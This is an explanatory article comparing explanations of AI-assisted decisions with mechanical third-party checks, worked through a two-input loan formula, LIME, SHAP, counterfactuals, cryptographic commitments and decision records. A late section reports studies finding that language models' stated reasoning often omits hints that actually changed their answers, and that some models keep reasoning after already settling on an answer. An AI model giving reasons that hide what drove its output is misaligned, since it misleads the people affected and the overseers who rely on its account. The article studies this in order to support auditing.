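# Explaining AI decisions and letting third parties check them

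## What it means to explain a decision and what it means to check one

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. The provider, meaning whoever runs such a system and answers for its decisions, can support an output in two ways. It can explain why the system produced the output, or it can give a third party evidence to test a claim about the output. The third party may be an applicant, auditor, court or regulator with reason not to take the provider's word. Research on explanation is called explainable AI. The methods of checking come mostly from cryptography, software verification and auditing, and the two bodies of work have had little to do with each other.

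One refused loan is enough to show the difference. Suppose a bank scores its applicants with this formula, income and debt both in thousands:

score = 0.5 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt

The bank lends to anyone who scores 0.60 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 scores 0.5 + 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.56, and the bank turns her down. A reader can work through this model by hand, unlike real credit models, which take dozens or hundreds of inputs.

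### Four claims about one refusal

If the applicant objects, the bank can defend itself with any of four claims. They sound alike in a letter, but each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What the bank asserts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of origin | A named model, given a named input, produced this output: the formula, fed 30 and 12, gave 0.56 | The formula and the input, assurance that nobody has altered either, and a recalculation |
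| Claim of correctness | The output is right by a stated standard: under the lending rule, this applicant should not get the loan | The standard in precise form, and the true facts about the applicant |
| Claim about the system | The model as a whole has some property: it approves similar shares of men and women | Decisions on many applicants, or a proof about the formula |
| Claim of reasons | Certain factors produced the output: her debt was too high for her income | The formula, or permission to run it with the inputs changed |

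Suppose her payslips show an income of 36, but a clerk typed 30. The claim of origin is still true, because the formula did produce 0.56 from what the clerk entered. But the refusal is wrong, because she scores 0.62 with the right income. Correctness also depends on which standard the bank uses. If the refusal is correct only if she would have failed to repay, no evidence can ever settle whether it was correct, since the bank never made the loan. Engineers call a precise statement of what counts as correct a specification, and Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, warn against expecting too much from one. A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy.

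People most often confuse the claim about the system with the others. The formula has no entry for sex, but it will approve fewer women if women in the bank's area carry more debt at the same income. Nobody could learn that from a single refusal. Conversely, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that statistics on a system's overall performance cannot be used to assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. Han (2026) applies the point to lending in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, noting that a bank can be unable to substantiate one denial even when its system is fair across an entire portfolio.

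Identifying the reason for a decision is difficult even with only two inputs. The applicant would score 0.60 if her debt were cut to 10, but also if her debt stayed the same and her income rose to 34. Either her debt or her income could therefore be given as the reason.

### What counts as an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, define an explanation as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. A general account of how a bank scores people does not qualify, because it does not cover the decision about a particular applicant. They say a useful explanation should let an observer work out how much a given input influenced the output, and should answer at least one of three questions.

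- What were the main factors? Her income added 0.30 to the score and her debt took off 0.24.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Yes, a debt of 10 would have been low enough.
- Why did two similar cases come out differently? A neighbour with the same income got her loan because she owes 2,000 less, which is worth 0.04.

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. If the bank wrote that the applicant's employment history was too short, the explanation would be unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible, because the formula doesn't use employment history.

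Other unfaithful accounts are harder to spot. "The bank refuses anyone who owes more than 11" and "the bank refuses anyone who earns less than 31" both fit this refusal, but neither is the bank's rule. Somebody who earns 60 and owes 12 scores 0.86 and gets the loan, and so does somebody who earns 30 and owes nothing. The applicant knows only her own case, so she cannot tell either account from the true one. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that infinitely many explanations fit one decision, just as infinitely many functions fit one data point. They distinguish introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from rationalisations after the fact, and add that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

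Most explanations of complex models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them after the output. Feature attribution, for example, assigns each input a share of the result. Researchers disagree about whether there is a true explanation for such a step to find. Sheh and Monteath hold that exactly one explanation matches the system's underlying process. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that there is generally no unique true reason in a complicated model.

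The two positions are closer than they look. The computation ran in one particular way, and a printout of every internal number would record it. Sheh and Monteath concede that such a printout, though introspective, would be too long to understand. To turn it into a sentence in a letter, someone has to choose what to leave out, and Bordt and colleagues are right that no neutral rule governs that choice. Requiring an explanation to be faithful to the computation therefore rules out many candidates, such as the employment history, but does not determine which of the rest to give.

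### What makes a check mechanical

A mechanical check is a fixed procedure that a third party can run on given evidence to accept or reject a claim. To check the claim of origin, the third party applies the formula to the recorded income and debt, and accepts the claim if the result matches the score in the letter.

A good check is complete and sound. It is complete if it accepts true claims, given the proper evidence, and sound if it rejects false ones, except with a small stated probability. The exception matters when the check relies on chance, as many do.

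Suppose the bank claims that it scored all 10,000 of last year's applicants by the formula, and an auditor recalculates 300 of them, picked at random. If the claim is true, all 300 scores match and the auditor accepts it. If the bank got 1 score in 100 wrong, the chance that the sample misses every error is about 0.99 to the power 300, or just under 5%. With three such samples, the chance falls below 1 in 8,000. But if the bank miscalculated exactly one score, a single sample has a 97% chance of missing it. Whether a check is sound therefore depends on the exact claim being checked. This procedure is a sound check that fewer than 1% of the scores are wrong, but it is almost useless for checking that none are.

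A claim can also be true even if a check rejects it. Katz observes in *Notes on Complexity Theory* that a flawed proof leaves the person checking it unconvinced, though the statement may still be true. If the bank has lost the record of the applicant's income, for example, the check of origin ends in rejection, even though the score may be right.

An expert's judgment is different. An experienced loan officer could read the file and call the refusal reasonable, and might well notice something the formula leaves out, such as a new job that starts next month. But a second officer might disagree, and neither opinion comes with a stated error probability.

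The provider's own audit fails as a check for another reason. Even if the bank's staff ran the recalculation above correctly and reported the result honestly, the applicant would have only the bank's word that they had done it. Bordt and colleagues use the denial of a loan as their standard case of opposed interests, in which the bank expects the applicant to use whatever it tells her against it and so has little incentive to tell her much. Edward Felten's test of an accountable algorithm, published on the blog Freedom to Tinker in 2012, is therefore whether a sceptical member of the public can verify afterwards that a particular output is correct.

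### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A sceptic who recalculates a score needs to know that the formula and the input are the ones the bank used at the time. The bank's own logs are not enough because, as Kroll and colleagues note, whoever controls the logs can rewrite them to show events that never happened. Cryptography offers three simple tools to guard against such tampering.

A hash is a short value that a public function computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

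A signature is a value that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the keyholder signed that exact message, but the signature is not evidence that the message is true.

A commitment is a short published value that keeps a file's contents hidden and prevents its owner from later changing the file unnoticed. A common way to make one is to add a long random string to the file and publish the hash of the whole. Without the string, anyone who saw the hash of "income 30, debt 12" could guess the contents by hashing all of the roughly 40,000 pairs of whole numbers up to 200 and seeing which one matched.

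This example uses all three together. In March the bank writes its formula and the 0.60 threshold into a file, adds a random string and prints the hash in a newspaper. In May it refuses the applicant and sends her a signed letter with her income, her debt and her score. In July she sues. The bank gives the court the file and the string. The court computes the hash, confirms that it matches the one in the newspaper, and then calculates the score of 0.56 for itself. If the March file had contained a penalty for certain postcodes, the bank could not replace it with a file that left the penalty out, because the new file would have a different hash. The bank also cannot deny the figures in the letter, because it signed them.

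Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the bank could still refuse to open the commitment, or could have sealed gibberish in March. In either case, the court would know that the bank had misbehaved but not how, and might assume the worst about the missing file.

A bank may have a legitimate reason to keep its formula secret, even from the applicant's lawyers. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about a statement except that it is true. The bank can use one to show that the formula it committed to produces the committed outcome from the committed input, while keeping all three secret.

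### Explained, checked, both or neither

Explaining a decision and checking it differ in practice as well as in definition. Han describes a bank that has a faithful explanation for a mortgage denial but has not kept the records needed to reconstruct the decision. Even if every word of the explanation is true, an examiner who arrives six months later cannot check it.

A lottery is the reverse case. Kroll and colleagues discuss the lottery the US State Department uses to allot a limited number of visas, and show how software could run it so that outsiders can verify it. The department would commit to the program in advance and draw a random starting number, called a seed, by a public procedure. The program would compute the winners from the seed, and anyone could later repeat the run (a replay) and get the same list. A losing entrant could confirm that she lost by the rules, but the only explanation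 for why she lost and her neighbour won would be chance.

Clinicians in New Zealand use PREDICT, a statistical model, to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) gives a complete account of how the model works. PREDICT is a regression formula, so a doctor who has the formula can check a patient's estimated risk by recalculating it, and can explain the estimate by identifying which terms raised it.

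In Han's experiment on credit data, a routine model refresh, with no tampering, moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to change a denial into an approval. An auditor who has only the refreshed model can neither reproduce the earlier denial nor explain it, because that model did not make the decision.

### Checking an explanation

An explanation is a claim about the reasons for a decision, and some such claims can be checked mechanically. To check "With a debt of 10 you would have got the loan", anyone who can run the formula enters 30 and 10, gets 0.60 and accepts the claim. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes the same case for job applicants. A candidate who hears only that an opaque system rejected her has nothing to challenge. If the employer tells her that stand-ins for a protected trait lowered her score by a stated number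 of points, and that she would have advanced without that reduction, she can dispute that specific claim.

However, it is easy to check only whether a stated reason matches the facts, when the claim that matters is that it affected the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening by large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), tests whether the stated reasons agree with the résumé. It states that such agreement does not establish what happened inside the model. The bank's letter would pass this kind of test if it cited a debt of 12, because she does owe 12, even if the formula ignored debt.

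Checking whether the stated reasons drove a decision requires changing the inputs and watching the output. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models, comparing the importance a model reports for each factor with the factor's measured influence. It focuses mainly on third-party auditors who can run only a few tests. If auditors choose which factors to test from the explanation, a bank whose model used postcodes could escape scrutiny by not mentioning them. The paper's remedy is to reserve a small share of the tests for factors chosen without regard to the explanation. Experiments on five models and four benchmarks fit this analysis, though the models responded reliably to the incentive created by the audit rule only when the researchers spelled it out.

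Merry and colleagues build the need for evidence into their idea of an explanation. For them an explanation pairs a hypothesis about what some part of a model does with evidence that the hypothesis is true. They call a claim about a model verifiable if there is a method, "accepted by the intended audience as epistemically adequate", for determining whether the claim describes the model's behaviour accurately. (Others use the word quite differently. For Patil and Heinrichs, in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, a verifiable system is one that makes extra predictions which people can compare with known facts.)

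Merry and colleagues deliberately accept a range of methods, including mathematical derivation, experiment, logical inference and computation, because different communities accept different standards of proof. They use a drug as an analogy. A patient can understand that beta-blockers ease performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down, and can use that claim without reading the trials, which a pharmacologist can go through.

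That tolerance is sensible for a definition that has to serve both hospitals and courts, but it causes a problem when the parties distrust each other. The bank's internal audit report may satisfy a regulator but not the applicant, so the same claim can be verifiable for one and not for the other.

A mechanical check leaves less room for that disagreement. People still have to agree that the procedure is good, and an applicant who cannot compute a hash has to rely on somebody's software. But she can choose whose software to use, and anyone who repeats the same steps on the same evidence gets the same verdict. A sound check also has a numerical limit on how often it will accept a false claim, whereas experiments, as Merry and colleagues admit, show only that a claim is consistent with the behaviour observed so far.

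The drawback is that a claim has to be exact before a procedure can check it. "Your debt was too high for your income" must become "at a debt of 10 the score would have been 0.60", and part of what the applicant wanted to know may get lost, such as whether it was fair to count the debt at all. Merry and colleagues remark that a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world. The bank could open its commitment, reproduce the score of 0.56 and prove the statement about a debt of 10 even if debt had nothing to do with whether people repay.

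## How explanations are produced and how far an outsider can test them

A person can see why the two-input loan formula refused an applicant, but not why a credit model that combines hundreds of decision trees did, so providers run a second program to explain the model's decisions. Most of these programs treat the model as a black box. They alter the inputs, record how the output changes, and summarize the results in a few numbers or a sentence. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All of them require the provider to make choices that can change the reason an applicant is given.

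### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks almost straight up close. It explains a single output in four steps.

1. It makes many altered copies of the input, often several thousand.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
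3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear formula with only a few inputs, and reports that formula's coefficients as the explanation.

In simplified notation, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model being explained and z runs over the altered copies. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original input and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, which keeps the explanation short.

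The loan score is already linear, so LIME would recover the bank's own slopes of 0.01 per thousand of income and −0.02 per thousand of debt. By that measure, debt matters twice as much as income. But a thousand is an arbitrary unit, and the bank could equally report slopes per standard deviation, a measure of how widely an input varies. If the standard deviation in the bank's data is 20 thousand for income and 5 thousand for debt, the slopes become 0.20 and −0.10, and income matters twice as much as debt.

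The width σ of the neighbourhood around the applicant matters too, especially if the bank explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score. If σ is very small, every copy that carries any weight is also a refusal, so the fitted slopes are close to zero, as if neither income nor debt had mattered.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can still be very useful for finding faults in one's own model. In one example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that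 the accuracy figure is misleading and knows what to fix.

### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its contributors. In SHAP, the contributors are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, which may be that of one typical applicant or the average over many.

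The program starts from the reference and swaps in the applicant's own values one at a time, noting how much each swap changes the score. The result can depend on the order, so the program goes through every order and averages. An input's share, called its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out input i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

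Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the score among the inputs meets three conditions. The shares plus the reference's score must add up to the output. A missing input must get a share of zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its share must not fall.

For a linear score, the formula reduces to the input's weight times the difference between its value and the reference value. Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 12, with someone who has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Income contributes 0.01 × (30 − 40) = −0.10 and debt contributes −0.02 × (12 − 10) = −0.04. These add up to −0.14, the full difference between her score of 0.56 and the reference score of 0.70. The table repeats the calculation for two other references.

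| Reference (income, debt) | Reference's score | Income's share | Debt's share | Main reason for the low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 10 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.04 | Income |
| 32, 5 | 0.72 | −0.02 | −0.14 | Debt |
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | +0.30 | −0.24 | Debt, with income in her favour |

Every row is correct, and in each the reference's score and the two shares add up to 0.56. Lundberg and Lee's proof gives no reason to prefer one row over another, because the division is unique only once someone has chosen the reference.

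The bank also has to choose what to explain. Suppose it explains the decision, counting a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, and uses the reference with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Lowering only the income to 30 gives a score of 0.60, just enough for a loan, and raising only the debt to 12 gives 0.66, which is also enough. Whichever change comes second therefore causes the refusal, so income and debt each get half the blame. With the other reference, an income of 32 and a debt of 5, raising only the debt to 12 causes a refusal, but lowering only the income to 30 does not, so debt gets all the blame.

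Lenders have no agreed reference against which to compare a refused applicant. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a common practice of using someone who has close to the best possible value on every input. The paper suggests that a typical value, such as the median, is arguably more reasonable. Another option is the nearest set of input values that the bank would have approved, but this differs between applicants, which makes it harder to explain to customers.

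The same ambiguity appears in more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Her missed payments were the main reason for her score when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When she was compared instead with narrow passers whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, the main reason for the same score was her use of credit.

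An outsider who knows the reference can test a SHAP explanation. With two inputs, four queries to the model are enough to recompute both shares. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so programs estimate the shares from a sample. Some combinations also describe people who could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and the percentage of credit used as a single input because replacing one without the others would produce an impossible record.

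### Counterfactuals: a change that would have reversed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed leaving the workings of the model aside and telling people what would have had to be different. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

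λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The desired output is y′, and d measures the distance between the real input x and the altered one. The program raises the weight λ until the model's output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median), then summing across all inputs. A change of a given size therefore adds less distance if the input varies a lot between people. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, so the result fits in a sentence.

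The refused applicant would have got the loan with a debt of 10 thousand or an income of 34 thousand. The 2 thousand change in debt is smaller than the 4 thousand change in income. But if each change is divided by the median absolute deviation for that variable, and this is 10 thousand for income and 4 thousand for debt, the distances are 0.4 for income and 0.5 for debt, so the income change is now the closer one.

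A poor measure of distance can give absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With a simple distance that didn't adjust for the inputs' different scales, the search produced earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance they recommend, it changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades, and it also changed both Black students' race to white.

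That is evidence that the network treated those two students differently because of their race. For the three white students, the search changed only the exam score, but race may still have affected their predictions. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a smaller debt would have led to approval without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

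Counterfactuals are much easier to test than shares, because one query to the bank's model is enough and nobody has to agree about references. The tester does need assurance that the bank is answering with the model that made the decision.

However, a single query confirms only that the change works. Confirming that no smaller change would have worked would require searching every set of inputs closer to the applicant's own. The statement also assumes that all other inputs stay fixed, which may not be true in practice. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose years of service that also counted in their favor.

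### How much explanations vary

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that agreement depended heavily on the kind of data. For images divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the patches in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. For news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.

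Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the loan example, LIME can rank debt first because a thousand of debt changes the score more than a thousand of income, while SHAP can rank income first because the applicant's income is further below the reference. Both rankings are correct, but the letter the applicant gets depends on which method is used.

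*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on 32,581 loan applications. The two methods' lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but the methods agreed only weakly on the order. A lender who sends an applicant only the two or three main reasons needs the order to be right.

Explanations can also change when nothing important about the case has changed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested SHAP and LIME on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. Because both methods rely on random sampling, Patel first measured how much their results varied between repeated runs. The share that SHAP gave to age changed by more than this variation under all six ways of banding age. LIME's share did so under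 only two, partly because its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's.

For between 45% and 94% of people, SHAP's share for age changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. But the ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. The instability Patel found would therefore matter to an auditor who compares the exact shares, but probably not to an applicant whose letter lists the main reasons. Banding also changes the model's input, so the experiment does not show that SHAP itself is at fault.

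Bordt and colleagues varied the model instead. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even where they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so a plausible-looking explanation is poor evidence that a model has learned anything.

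Testing competing explanations for faithfulness may not settle which one to keep, because there are many tests and they can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of the three, sufficiency, measures whether the stated reasons would be enough on their own to produce the output. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how much the output would change without those reasons.

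Suppose another lender adds 0.8 to an applicant's risk score for a past default, a past bankruptcy or both, and 0.1 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three scores 0.9. The default alone would give 0.8, so it does well on sufficiency, but removing it leaves the score at 0.9 because the bankruptcy still adds 0.8. The short history alone would give only 0.1, so it does badly on sufficiency, but it does better than the default on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score by 0.1.

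Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to a US bank's proposed method for selecting the reasons given in refusal notices, and find that the setting supports some of the method's choices and leaves others open. An auditor who reports that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" therefore needs to say which test was used and why it suits the case.

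### What a recipient can conclude

Even a correct explanation may reveal very little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely when an explanation is informative. An applicant who receives a score from a bank can narrow the models it might be using to those that fit what she knows and would have given her that score. The explanation then excludes any of these models that do not fit it. It is informative if this can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other people. If every pattern is still possible, she has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats anyone else.

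If the applicant knows that the score is a linear formula with two inputs, LIME's slopes are extremely informative. She can use the slopes, 0.01 and −0.02, and her own score of 0.56 to work out the constant, 0.5, which completes the formula. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP gives her no information in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. For almost any sample of other people, a deep enough tree could produce any predictions and still give her the same score and the same shares. They prove similar results for slopes and ordinary counterfactuals on other flexible model classes, and collecting many explanations does not help.

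The methods become informative again if she knows the model is simple in a specific way, such as a tree with limited depth. Even for very flexible models, a counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because everyone closer to her than that point must get the same decision she did. But she cannot confirm with a single query that it is the closest, and practical search programs do not guarantee it.

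The standard is strict, since an explanation counts as uninformative unless it rules something out with certainty. Banks do not choose their models at random from all conceivable trees, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations remain useful for exploring data and finding bugs. Their results cover only data in tables. But a third party who has reason to distrust the bank cannot assume that its model is well behaved, so the strict standard is the relevant one for her. The bank could help by publishing a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation, though she would need a way to check that limit.

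Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering incentives. Comparing several explanations is useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when a company debugs its own model, but when interests conflict, the party that writes the explanation can pick the method, settings and reference data that produce the reason hardest to challenge. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank could choose among them without saying anything false. Patel also cites work showing that harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations can hide a biased model's use of a forbidden factor.

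Bordt and colleagues argue that giving an examiner access to the system does not make the explanations useful to her. She must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation is related to its decisions. But if she can query it, she can look for discrimination directly by comparing decisions on cases she chooses, and she no longer needs the explanation. Access to the source code would let her rule out a rigged explanation program, but she still could not determine which of several honest explanations was correct.

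This is convincing for a regulator investigating discrimination, but less so for a single applicant, who usually cannot query the model and wants to know about her own case. If the bank tells her "a debt of 10 would have been enough", a court or regulator with access to the model can later test that claim. But no query can refute "your income was the main reason" until the bank names its method and reference. If the bank has to fix both before it sees any applications, the claim becomes testable and the bank can no longer choose them to produce a convenient reason. It could also prove cryptographically that it had run the promised method. The choice of reference would still favour some reasons over others, but it would be disclosed and the same for every applicant.

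### Models simple enough to read

Another answer is to use models that people can understand directly, such as short scorecards and small decision trees. These don't need a second program to explain them, which could misreport how they work. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises her argument that after-the-fact explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and offer no formal guarantee of accountability.

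The loan formula is such a model, and it shows one limit of Rudin's proposal. Anyone who has the formula knows exactly what it computes, but every row of the SHAP table describes it correctly, so the bank still has to choose a main reason.

A model's readability also depends on its size and on whether it is disclosed. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of inputs matter, even if every weight is shown. And an applicant can't read even a simple formula if the bank keeps it secret.

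Using a simpler model may also reduce accuracy. Pratama and Tseng describe the advantage of tree-based models over simple regression in credit scoring as "material but not overwhelming". Their results suggest that such gains can shrink once a lender turns scores into decisions. Their elaborate combination of models ranked applicants better than its strongest component, but at the chosen threshold it caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a well-tuned random forest. A random forest is itself too complex to read, so this does not show that a scorecard would have done as well. Still, the small difference suggests that a lender should measure how much a simpler model would worsen actual decisions before ruling it out.

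Leonelli's more basic objection is that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. If an agency needs software to read letters and medical reports, a scorecard cannot do that. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract the facts and leaving the decision to a separate, readable model of probabilities that experts have specified in advance. For a benefit claim, the readable model would include factors such as residency, income and employment status, and an appellant could challenge a particular link in it. But the language model would still interpret the documents, and Leonelli calls this translation step the most technically uncertain part of the design.

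### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can write an explanation in plain English, which neither LIME nor SHAP can do, so some developers use one to turn numerical shares into a letter. Pratama and Tseng gave phi-2, a small model that was already old by 2026, the four most important factors in a credit decision and told it to describe how they changed the risk. In one case they audited, it described three factors as raising the risk when, according to the numbers, they lowered it. One case with a weak model is little evidence of how often better models make this mistake. With any model, though, it is sensible to compare the direction of each factor in the finished text with the numbers before sending the letter, and a program can do this automatically.

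Explanations are harder to test when the language model also makes the decision, because there are then no numbers to compare with the text. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, researchers ask a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

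Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential test of this kind in the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

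Those models answered without the long reasoning phase that later ones have. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that have this phase. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Later work suggests that these rates depend on the model, the task and whether one examines the reasoning or the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without a reasoning phase, though the study used only one kind of hint, in which the user favours a certain answer. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines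 this gap, hypothesising that when a model follows a misleading hint, words connected with the hint appear more in the reasoning than in the final answer. If so, an applicant who receives only the final answer gets the less faithful part of the output.

Some tests check whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. According to *Lie to Me*, researchers have cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, that half wasn't necessary. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that examined models' internal activity and found that some settle on an answer early, then keep producing reasoning as if they were still working it out.

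An outsider can run only some of these tests. If a bank uses a language model to read loan applications, an auditor with query access could submit the same application twice, once with a note saying that a colleague would refuse it, and check whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention the note. Cutting the model's reasoning short or reading its internal activity requires access that providers rarely give. Hint tests also reveal omissions only of factors that the tester thought to plant.

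Stated reasoning still gives auditors useful leads. If a model writes that an applicant lives in a risky area, an auditor can vary the address and see whether the decision changes. If the model does not mention the address, the auditor learns little, just as a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. *Lie to Me* discusses a related property, monitorability, which is whether someone reading the reasoning can tell what matters about the model's behaviour. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors.

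For some tasks, developers can ensure that the answer comes from the written steps. The language model translates the problem into a formal language, and an ordinary program computes the answer from that translation. *Lie to Me* notes that this does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where no such translation is feasible.

Written steps can also be worth checking even if the model didn't use them to produce its answer. If a model writes that 0.5 + 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.56 and that the bank requires 0.60, anyone with the lending rule and the applicant's true figures can confirm that the refusal is correct. It would still be correct if the model had reached it in a different way, but the steps would then not be the model's actual reasons.

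## Keeping a record and running the decision again

The most direct way to check a claim of origin is to replay the decision, which means running it again from the record. This takes a few seconds for the two-input loan formula. A bank that uses a language model to read applications and look up credit files has to record far more, and a replay may give a different answer even when the record is complete and accurate.

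### What the record has to contain

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the model received it | The auditor enters the applicant's true income of 36, but the model received 30 |
| The model version, ideally the model itself | A newer version decides the case differently |
| The settings and standing instructions | The same model follows different instructions, or picks its words more randomly |
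| The random seed | Every random choice comes out differently |
| The results that tools returned | The credit file looks different in July from how it looked in May |
| The policy in force | The score matches, but the bank has since moved the threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 |

Many organisations keep only the prompt and the answer. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls this a transcript, not an audit trail. In its example, an employee asks an internal assistant about executive pay and gets an accurate answer drawn from files the employee had no right to see. The transcript doesn't show which files the system retrieved or whether an access check ran.

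If several models pass work along a chain, the bank also needs the messages between them. Han gives the example of a model that summarises an application and leaves out part of the income. The model that makes the decision never receives the missing part, so its own record looks complete.

### How a hash chain exposes later edits

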